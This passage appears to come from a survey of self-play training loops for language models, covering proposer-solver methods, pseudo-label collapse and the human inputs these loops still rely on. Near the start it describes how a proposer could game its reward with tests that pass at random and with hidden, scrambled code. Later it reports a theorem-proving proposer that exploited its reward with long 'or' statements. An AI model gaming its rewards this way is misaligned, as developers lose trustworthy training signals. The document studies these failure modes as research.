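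Wei and colleagues argue that a clever enough proposer could defeat the loop even with real tests. It could write a test that passes at random one time in five, which would keep the success rate close to the ideal whatever the solver did. Banning random tests wouldn't be enough, because the proposer could hide similar behaviour in the code and scramble the whole project so that the solver couldn't find it. The researchers recommend limiting self-play, although more of it made AlphaZero stronger. They would keep the proposer close to its original instructions and base its tasks on large amounts of varied real code.

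### Long tasks with checkpoints

Some tasks involve a long series of actions, such as finding a mug in a simulated house, washing it and putting it in a cupboard. A proposer given only a description of the house may set a task that can't be done, because there is no mug or the cupboard doesn't open. Writing such tasks by hand is slow. The tasks for AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps for testing agents, took five months to write.

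*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer carry out each task before setting it. The proposer explores the environment, writes out a goal and achieves it, marking subtasks along the way. The system saves the state of the environment after each subtask and at the end. The solver then starts from the same initial state with only a written description of the task, and succeeds if it reaches the same final state. The proposer has already shown that the task is possible, and no model has to judge the result. A filter rejects tasks whose descriptions mention objects or apps the proposer never used, but a vague description could still pass, and the solver might then fail despite interpreting it reasonably.

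The saved states also allow partial credit. A solver that completes the task scores 1, and one that fails scores the share of subtasks it completed. If the mug task's two marked subtasks are finding the mug and washing it, an attempt that stops after finding the mug scores 0.5. Partial credit matters most for hard tasks. At a 5% success rate, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, but partial credit still lets GRPO learn from the attempts that got further.

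The proposer and solver are separate copies of one model, trained in turn. The proposer's difficulty reward, $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, peaks when the solver's measured success rate $\hat p$ is 50%. The proposer also earns small bonuses for marking distinct subtasks and for using a variety of actions. Over training in AppWorld, the average number of subtasks per task rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. A larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks, which suggests that the subtask bonus did not encourage pointless steps.

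The table gives success rates in AppWorld and two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). The AppWorld model has 30 billion weights and the others have 4 billion. Self-Challenging is an earlier method in which a fixed proposer writes the tasks and the programs that check them.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
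| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Training on human-written tasks still gave better results than self-play alone, though only by 3 points in AppWorld. Combining the two worked best in all three environments, but the combined version trained for 200 extra steps, which may explain some of its advantage over human-written tasks alone.

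Liu and colleagues also tested a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring. This left no final state to compare with, so the system treated the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. In ScienceWorld, this version scored 4.8%, below the model's score before training. Letting the proposer explore and carry out the task raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks with partial credit raised it to 42.9%.

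## Answers without an outside check, and why loops collapse

Python can check what a short program returns, but no such tool can check the answers to most questions in ordinary language. One substitute is to have the model answer a question several times and treat the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. When Explorer-Zero used pseudo-labels and its proposer set tasks without carrying them out first, its ScienceWorld score fell below where it started. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a whole loop on pseudo-labels. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, and another copy supplies the answers by majority vote.

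### A vote in place of an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn with GRPO. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of the ten that give the most common answer, the proposer receives

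$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do.

Suppose the proposer writes, "A bakery raises the price of a roll by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. How much has the price changed overall?" The price has fallen by 4%, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Of the solver's ten answers, five are "no change", three are "4% lower" and two are other numbers. The proposer earns the full reward of 1 because half the answers agree, and the wrong answer "no change" becomes the pseudo-label.

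After five training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 problems for the solver, and a filter keeps those whose most common answer got three to seven votes. This removes problems that are too easy. Huang and colleagues also expected it to remove many ambiguous problems, because answers to them tend to scatter. The bakery problem stays in because its most common answer got five votes. The solver then trains for 15 steps. On the bakery problem, it earns 1 for "no change" and 0 for any other answer. If its attempts split evenly again, GRPO gives each "no change" answer a score of +1 and each of the others −1, so the update makes the correct answer less likely. In the next round, the proposer trains against the updated solver.

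### Three good rounds, then a decline

Despite such errors, the loop worked at first. In three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 49.07. About a third of that gain didn't depend on training the proposer, since a solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer reached 45.01. For the 8-billion-weight model, about two-thirds of the gain was independent of that training.

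The pseudo-labels got worse in the meantime. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the majority answers with GPT-4o's. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check against Gemini gave lower figures, which fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds and to 42% in the fourth. The true accuracy of the labels is therefore uncertain, but both checks show a steep fall. In the fourth round, the average mathematics score dropped to 46.52. Smaller models declined earlier, and one with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round.

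Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds. Under their evaluation settings, Qwen3-4B-Base's score started at 46.17, peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth. By then the majority answer was correct for only about 2% of the properly posed questions, counting missing answers and unresolved comparisons as wrong.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. Huang and colleagues found that models began to fail at different levels of label accuracy. The smallest model started to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until about 49% were. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases, as can happen in pretraining on a model's own text. Using one set of weights to both write and answer questions, as Absolute Zero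 does, made R-Zero less stable. The shared model peaked after one round and had less accurate labels throughout, which they attribute to overconfidence when a model answers its own questions.

### More agreement, less accuracy

A calculation shows how a loop can gain from partly wrong labels and later lose from them. Suppose a solver gives its most common answer in 50% of its attempts at every question, and where that answer is wrong, it gives the correct one in 30% of attempts. Training then raises the most common answer's share to 90%, and where that answer is wrong, the remaining 10% of attempts are correct.

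| Questions with a correct pseudo-label | Agreement before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 50%, 90% | 42% | 58% |
| 3 of 10 | 50%, 90% | 36% | 34% |
| 1 of 10 | 50%, 90% | 32% | 18% |

In the first row, for example, accuracy after training is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. The solver's reward rises by the same amount in all three rows, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell whether the solver was getting better or worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise found that rewards rose in a loop like Absolute Zero's while the learnable content of the tasks fluctuated.

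R-Zero's proposer makes the lower rows more likely. It gets the highest reward when the solver's answers split, which can happen because a problem is hard or because it has no proper answer. For example, "A baker sells half of the rolls and then a few more. How many are left?" would produce a range of answers. When Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol examine samples of R-Zero's questions, it classified 76.5% as valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Only about 28% of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid. The filter lowered the share of valid questions, presumably because it discards questions that the solver answers consistently, and many of those are well posed.

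One experiment tested whether invalid questions harm training. A copy of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, scored 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17. Another copy, trained on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions, scored 49.91.

A stricter filter can remove some unreliable votes. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also requires the most common answer to be clearly ahead of the runner-up. If it needed twice as many votes, the bakery problem's five-to-three vote would be rejected, but a misconception that won by seven votes to one would still pass. The full method, DiagEvo, also uses a second model to work out why the solver's failed attempts went wrong, and the proposer then targets recurring causes. It averaged 53.5 on nine benchmarks with the 4-billion-weight model, compared with 47.9 for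 R-Zero. An attempt still counts as failed if it disagrees with the majority, so the second model may sometimes diagnose an error in a correct solution.

Another option is to give the solver a bonus for rare answers, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines this for a method that trains on majority votes over existing questions. Near collapse, the attempts in a group earn only two different rewards, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between them. A bonus added before the division therefore has no effect until it is large enough to give the rare answer the higher reward. In an experiment with freely written answers, such a bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's attempts.

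### A gate matters more than a reward

To find out which part of a loop prevents collapse, researchers can use a task that Python can check and then withhold Python from one part at a time. *Survive or Collapse* did this with Qwen3-4B-Base. The model wrote short programs with inputs and predicted their output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The experiment varied three parts of the loop:

- With the data gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in a readable format went in.
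- The solver's reward depended either on matching Python's output or on agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The proposer earned more when the solver failed. Success meant matching either Python's output or the output that the proposer had predicted for its own program.

The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them with a small artificial language, using an interpreter in place of Python. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the artificial-language test.

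| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
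| Own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The Python model learned with the gate on even when neither reward used the true output, but it ended near zero with the gate off even when both rewards used the true output. Under the agreement reward, bad tasks earned more than good ones, so the reward did not limit their influence on training. They earned more because a solver can more easily agree with itself when a question has no clear answer.

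In the Python runs with the agreement reward and no gate, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. Within about 200 steps, its agreement reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. GRPO could not correct this, because when all 16 rewards are equal, every attempt gets a score of zero.

The runs that compared the solver's answers with Python's output failed for another reason. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on things like the order in which Python happens to list the members of a set. A solver can follow such a program perfectly and still give an answer that doesn't match Python's.

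The small language has no such programs. It has 15 operations on whole numbers, and an expression such as `MAX(ADD(x, 3), y)` always gives a single whole number, here 5 if x is 2 and y is 4. Without the gate, the runs that rewarded the solver for matching the true output stayed close to the untrained model's score. The test had only 150 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The runs with the agreement reward still fell well below the untrained model's score. The tendency to settle on a shared wrong answer therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of Python or on what the model learned about Python in pretraining.

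Checking the proposer against the truth can speed up the collapse. Without the gate, the Python solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own predictions. The researchers attribute this to the truth-checked proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver can reach a consensus sooner, whether or not that consensus is right. The effect may be specific to Python, since in the small language the run with the truth-checked proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

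*Survive or Collapse* concludes that better rewards can't make up for a missing gate. *ANCORA* (2026) offers some support, since training could collapse under all three difficulty rewards it tried for the proposer when there were no other safeguards. In one run, the score fell from 49.9% to 17.3% and later recovered to only about 35%. But the gate in *Survive or Collapse* is itself an outside check. In the third run of the table, the solver never receives the answer from Python, but Python still confirms that every question has one. R-Zero has no comparable check for word problems.

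### Small leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tested a gate that let through a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. Neither reward in these runs used Python's output. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test hardly changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak.

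A 5% leak can make much more than 5% of the training pool bad. If 80 of 100 proposals are bad, a 5% leak adds four of them to the 20 good ones, so one in six tasks in the pool is bad.

At a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average score across several kinds of coding test was still slightly higher than at the start. The average fell below its starting value only at leaks of 70% or more. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers, which a loop like R-Zero's lacks.

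A leak still lowered accuracy when it began after the model had learned the task. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. The loss was much larger than when the same leak was present from the start, so the harm from a small leak is hard to predict.

Even with a strict gate, learning eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, mostly because the others no longer suited the solver's level. Loosening the gate didn't help. The researchers suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

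### Teaching the solver to reject questions

The solver itself can screen problems stated in words. In R-Quest, proposed by Li, Huang and colleagues, the solver first learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to reply "invalid" when a question is contradictory or lacks information. During the loop, the solver tries each new question nine times, and R-Quest rejects the question if more than half of the replies are "invalid". The proposer loses reward for such questions. The solver also keeps practising on some of the labelled examples, and it continued to get better at spotting invalid questions over the ten rounds.

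After ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.92, its best result and 17 points above R-Zero's at the same stage. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94% of the proposer's questions valid. GPT-5.6-Sol had also labelled the examples, so this figure partly measures agreement with that model. The benchmark scores don't have this problem.

In the tenth round, the majority answer was still right for only about 55% of the valid questions. A solver can apparently keep improving despite many wrong labels if most of its questions make sense, as in the calculation above.

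R-Quest also rejects repeated questions. When the researchers removed only the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. Removing only the repetition check caused a mild decline, and performance stayed above the base model's score.

### Old problems in new words

R-Zero already penalizes repetition. It uses BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, to group similar questions in a batch, then lowers each question's reward by the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score after three rounds was 45.76 instead of 49.07. But the method compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch.

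Two math problems can require the same calculation but share few words. In one, a farm's 20 chickens and rabbits have 56 legs between them. In the other, a bakery has packed 56 rolls into 20 packages, some holding two rolls and some four. The number of rabbits and the number of larger packages are both eight. In a sample of questions from R-Zero's fifth round, Li, Huang and colleagues found that three types of problem made up almost 60%. Grouping by BLEU had split the most common type into 22 groups. In a batch of 128 questions, 44 of the same type would each lose 0.34 points of reward if they were in a single group, but less than 0.02 if they were split into 22 pairs.

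In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, as if the questions were becoming more varied. Yet GPT-4o judged that the share of new questions repeating an earlier one rose from 71% at first to 84% by the fifth round. R-Diverse instead compares how questions are solved. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names, so the farm and the bakery produce nearly the same code. A second model converts the code into a list of numbers to make similarity easy to calculate. The proposer then loses reward for questions that are similar to others in the batch or in a memory of all previous rounds. Some old questions also return to the solver's training set to limit forgetting.

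With R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B-Base improved in each of five rounds and reached a score of 52.59, while with R-Zero its score fell from 49.07 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth. The share of questions that were variations on old ones dropped only from 59% to 53%. Removing the penalty based on the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing the wording lowered it by 2.1.

*OCNR*, presented at ICML 2026, also aims to stop the proposer from returning to old problems. It trains a small detector on the solver's internal representations of problems it has already practised. The proposer loses reward when the detector classifies a new problem as familiar. The detector therefore measures novelty relative to this solver and needs no coding model.

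The benefits looked smaller when another group tested both methods. In the comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues, the best score in five rounds was 49.10 for R-Zero, 49.57 for OCNR and 49.82 for R-Diverse. Their own method, R-Quest, reached 51.64, but they may have tuned it more carefully than the others. On a second model, OctoThinker-3B, OCNR did no better than R-Zero.

Too much pressure for novelty can also hurt performance. R-Quest compares each question with eight others from the batch and gives the proposer no difficulty reward if any is of the same type. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time, and one whose type makes up 30% passes about 6% of the time. With 16 comparisons, questions repeated less often, but mathematics scores were lower in every round. Harder versions of a familiar problem are probably worth practising.

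### Proposers that exploit their reward

A proposer can go wrong even when a program checks every answer. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove theorems in Lean, using a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each problem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for the solver to practise on. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate on that theorem, or zero if the solver never proved it or it was among the easiest in the batch.

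This worked well until about 4 million attempted proofs, when the proposer began to produce long statements of the form "this or that or that". The share of its theorems with such a conclusion rose above 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those in the original set. These statements suit the reward because an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is, so it is easy to write one that has a proof, while a long list of parts gives the solver many ways to go wrong. The solver had more provable theorems to train on, but they did little to help it with the original problems.

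To address this, the researchers added a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to the unsolved problem and how simply it is stated, and the proposer's reward is multiplied by that score. With the Guide, the theorems stayed close in form and length to those of the original set. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the 3,323 problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the fits varied by about 1.1 points. Both versions did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems.

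Showing the proposer an unsolved problem mattered more. When the researchers removed both this and the Guide, the proposer still wrote many theorems that were hard but provable, yet the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer avoided the long "or" statements, but the proposer could no longer adapt as the solver improved. The solver soon mastered everything the proposer wrote, and this version ended up behind the one with an exploitable reward.

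The solver's training can also leave the proposer without a useful reward. When the solver was trained with a method related to GRPO, its attempts became almost identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer then got no reward for nearly every theorem, and it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler method that trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proves at most half the time.

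People shaped the Guide more than its name suggests. The researchers did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw. The flaws appeared late, as they did in SCOPE.

### Anchoring tasks in documents and examples

A loop can also base its questions on material that people have written. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and asks for a question and an answer based on it. The solver sees only the question. SCOPE later used the same arrangement for open-ended tasks.

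One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer wrote a question that only required the diameter of the Moon. Later it wrote a problem about an alien planet with a moon the size of ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The problem was to find the distance to the star. The solver has to infer that the two distances have the same ratio as the two diameters, which gives about 150 million km, the same as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

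SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 benchmarks by 9.1 points, compared with 3.7 for R-Zero and 4.9 for Absolute Zero in the same set-up. SPICE scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. The proposer's reward peaks at a 50% success rate. Replacing it with Absolute Zero's reward lowered the average from 44.9 to 40.7, a bigger drop than earlier experiments with Absolute Zero itself would suggest.

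Basing a question on a document doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct. SPICE checks only the format of the proposer's output, so a proposer that misreads a passage can still produce a question with a wrong answer. The passage makes such errors less likely, and new passages keep introducing subjects that the proposer might not otherwise have covered.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses example questions instead of documents. Its method, R-Few, draws on 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers gathered from the web. The proposer's prompt for each new question contains zero to five of these examples. The solver trains on a mixture of the examples and the proposer's questions, restricted to those of medium difficulty. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

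| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All 232,000 examples, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the examples did slightly better than training on the whole collection, but for the smaller one it did clearly worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the examples when writing their own questions. Because the solver also trains on the examples directly, part of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come from ordinary training on good data.

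These differences of a few points depend on who measures them. The SPICE scores in the table come from SPICE's developers. Wei, Ding and colleagues took their SPICE scores from a different group, and in their comparison SPICE led R-Zero by 2.3 points on the smaller model but by only 0.1 on the larger one.

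## What people still supply

SPICE and R-Few reintroduce human writing into the training loop. R-Zero and Absolute Zero also depend on it, because both started from Qwen models, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. R-Zero's full title nevertheless ends with "from Zero Data", and Zhao and colleagues write that Absolute Zero learns without any external data.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero can fairly be called "zero data" in the sense that people wrote no tasks or answers for this stage of training. Both still depend on human data from pretraining and on a training process that people designed.

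STaR's addition experiments also used no human-written tasks. Zelikman and colleagues used a program to draw 50,000 random sums, so nobody had to write the sums or work out the answers by hand. But people still decided that the model should learn addition, how many digits the numbers would have, and how the model should write out the carrying.

Human material can also enter through a tool. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent on questions from a proposer, with no human-written training questions or answers. The agent searches for answers with an external tool, so the information it finds still comes from outside the training loop.

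### Seven inputs to five loops

The table shows who supplies each input. For SEAL, it covers only the experiments with Wikipedia passages.

| Input | STaR | Self-Rewarding | SEAL | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | People | People | People | People | People |
| Tasks | People, or a program for sums | Another model, after 3,200 human examples | People | The model | The model |
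| Answers | People; the model writes the reasoning | The model, after 3,200 human examples | People | Python | The model, by majority vote |
| Verifier | Match with the known answer | The model, trained on human rankings | GPT-4.1, using human answers | Python | Match with the majority answer |
| Prompts | People | People | People | People | People |
| Filters | People: keep correct solutions | People: keep the best and worst answers | People: keep the best self-edit | People: three checks on each program | People: keep questions with 3 to 7 matching answers out of 10 |
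| Stopping rule | People: when accuracy stops rising | People: after the third model | People: after two rounds | People: after a set number of steps | People: after three rounds |

The five systems differ only in their tasks, answers and verifiers. For all five, people wrote the base model's training text, the prompts, the filtering rule and the stopping rule.

The table doesn't show how much work each input takes. A filtering rule takes the same effort to write for a hundred tasks as for a million, while STaR needs another known answer for every additional word problem. Absolute Zero and R-Zero therefore save a lot of labour, even though people still supply four of the seven inputs.

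Some of these inputs also depend on one another. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the fixed model that wrote new tasks for Yuan and colleagues worked from eight examples in its prompt. STaR's ten worked examples for CommonsenseQA came from earlier research, and Zelikman and colleagues corrected a wrong answer in them before using them.

A hand-written filter can account for much of a self-training loop's success. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's filter, Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 47.35. Its average on three tests of general reasoning fell from 31.15 to 26.69, barely above the untrained model's 26.34. The loop's gains outside mathematics therefore depended almost entirely on a rule people had chosen.

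R-Zero's stopping rule matters just as much, because the 4-billion-parameter model got worse after the third round. The researchers detected the decline only by testing the model on problems with known answers.

The table leaves out the weight update because people designed it in all five systems. Cheong and colleagues point out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. In SEAL and in their own study, though, a fixed procedure updates the weights.

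### The human inputs to Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that Absolute Zero uses no external data. Their experiments support the narrower claim they make when discussing the results, that reasoning skills can emerge without human-curated data from the relevant domain.

The largest human input is the base model. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7B models, and the one specialised in code started behind in mathematics but finished slightly ahead. Earlier training on human code seems to have affected how much a model could gain from training on its own tasks.

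R-Zero's results also varied with the base model. The loop raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score by about 5.5 points, but OctoThinker-8B's by only 2.1. OctoThinker is a version of Meta's Llama with extra pretraining. Huang and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found that reinforcement learning worked poorly on Llama itself. So people had already prepared even the second model family in the experiment for reinforcement learning.

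The researchers also wrote Absolute Zero's prompts, with separate ones for proposing and solving each type of task. The proposer's prompts specify the output format and list the banned Python modules. The model writes the programs, but the researchers decided what makes a proposal acceptable.

The model also cannot invent a new type of task. The researchers chose the three types it uses, which ask for an output, an input or a program. That choice added more to the plain 7B model's score than training the model to propose tasks did.

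People designed Python, which is used to check the answers. Zhao and colleagues also chose to exclude programs with random outputs. They describe these programs as a promising extension, so the exclusion reflects what was convenient to check rather than what a model could usefully learn.

Finally, the evidence that Absolute Zero works comes from existing benchmarks. The model doesn't train on them, but researchers use them to decide which version of the method to prefer.

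None of these inputs gives the model the answer to a training question. Replacing tens of thousands of curated problems with a few prompts and an existing programming language is a real achievement. But Zhao and colleagues overstate this when they say that Absolute Zero, like AlphaZero, needs no human supervision. Absolute Zero's model had already learned from human text, whereas AlphaZero's network started from random weights.

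### A loop that starts from random weights

A loop would come much closer to using no human data if its models also started from random weights. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small networks in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. A generator network writes programs, a simulated machine runs them, and a learner network trains to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and sequences of bytes can encode text, images or sound.

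The machine is a universal Turing machine, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic commands, which do things like add 1 to a number, print it, move to the next number or repeat a set of steps. For example, `+[.++]` sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of commands runs without an error, so the loop needs no data gate to remove broken programs.

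The generator needs a reward that favours useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead reward output that would push the learner's weights along the path they have recently been following. For program $i$ with output $y_i$ in round $e$, the reward is

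$$r_i = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot \left(\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e\right)\right\rangle\right|$$

Here $L$ is the learner's loss on the output, and its gradient shows how training on that output would change the weights. The difference $\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e$ is the weights halfway through training so far minus the current weights. $P_e$ rescales each weight's contribution according to the size of the step the training method would take, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

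Suppose the learner has just two weights, which have moved from (0, 0) to (2, 0) since the halfway point. The difference is then (−2, 0). Ignoring $P_e$, three outputs might earn these rewards:

| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A harder version of a pattern the learner is picking up | (−0.5, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| Random bytes | (0.05, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| A sequence the learner has mastered | (−0.02, 0) | 0.04 |

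The random bytes have the largest gradient, but the learner has made no lasting progress in its direction. Patterns that recur across many programs keep pushing the weights the same way, while the effects of noise tend to cancel out. The reward resembles the one in *CompassPlay*, but uses the learner's own history instead of human reference problems.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, DNA, computer code and formal proofs, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell predictably as they spent more compute on self-play, following the curve

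$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute and $E$ is a floor that more compute doesn't remove. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much compute removed about 25% of the loss above the floor. Earlier studies of models trained directly on text found exponents between about 0.05 and 0.10. That doesn't mean self-play predicts text better, because its floor is higher. The learner can pick up general skills such as copying and counting, but no amount of self-play will teach it the name of a particular city. Cowsik and colleagues say that such facts have to come from contact with the world.

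### Comparison with random programs

The learner might have improved just by seeing the output of many programs. To test this, the researchers trained other learners on programs in the same language made of randomly chosen commands. These learners' loss fell much more slowly as compute increased.

The table shows results in bits per byte for models with a million weights. Lower is better, and giving all 256 byte values equal probability would score 8. For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the rewards within each batch, so programs received one another's rewards.

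| Test data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The shuffled version performs worse throughout, which Cowsik and colleagues cite as evidence that the reward has to go to the right programs. But it keeps about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on web text, and more than a third on images, so other parts of the procedure may account for much of the improvement. For instance, the system keeps an archive of programs sorted by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, and it makes small changes to programs from every category.

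The generator also found structured programs far sooner than random search would. By round 512, it had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic, and cubic sequences. The researchers searched 164 million random programs and found 1,526 simple arithmetic sequences but none of these four kinds. At the generator's rate of 1,024 new programs per round, they estimate that random search would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of them.

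Models trained on output from random artificial grammars, which people had designed to have the nested structure of language, predicted text and code better than the self-play models did. The self-play models did better on images, music and speech.

Ordinary training can also start from a self-play model instead of random weights. Doing so reduced the data a 24-million-weight model needed to finish training from 588 to 421 million bytes for images and from 496 to 320 million for audio. These figures don't include the self-play itself, and the difference in loss between the two starting points had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

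All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest model in the Absolute Zero experiments. The results show that a loop can learn something useful about natural data without training on any, but they don't show that a loop could replace human text in training a model that answers questions.

### What stayed human in self-play pretraining

People chose the reward. Cowsik and colleagues say they settled on it after trying several options on small models, and the choice made a large difference. On web text, comparing the gradient with only the latest training step raised the loss from 5.34 to 6.39. Rewarding the actual drop in the learner's loss on an output, which seems a more direct measure of progress, gave a loss of 7.40, hardly better than random programs.

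The researchers also used natural data to choose settings such as the learning rates and the batch size. The training loss gave them no obvious way to choose, because the generator keeps changing the data the learner has to predict, so they picked the settings with the lowest average loss on samples of web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaks a little information about natural data into the process. The text and DNA results are therefore not fully independent tests. They did not use images, speech or music to choose the settings, and loss on those also fell predictably.

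The programming language also contains human knowledge. The researchers added ten shortcuts to the eight basic commands, covering steps that are common in programs people write, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. One shortcut, `L`, multiplies a number by three and moves the result to the next position. The generator's geometric sequence program, `+[.L>]`, uses it repeatedly to print 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. The shortcuts make the generator's discovery of this program less impressive, but they don't explain its advantage over the random programs, which could use the same shortcuts.

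Of these systems, this one comes closest to using no human data, since no human text, image or recording directly changed its weights. People still designed much of it.

### Repeated training on a model's own text

Another way to find out what people contribute is to remove most of it. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues did this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), using OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pretraining text is public. They had a 7-billion-weight and a 13-billion-weight model each write a billion tokens, trained each on its own text, and repeated the process for three rounds. The models started writing either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The training used no tasks, answers or rewards.

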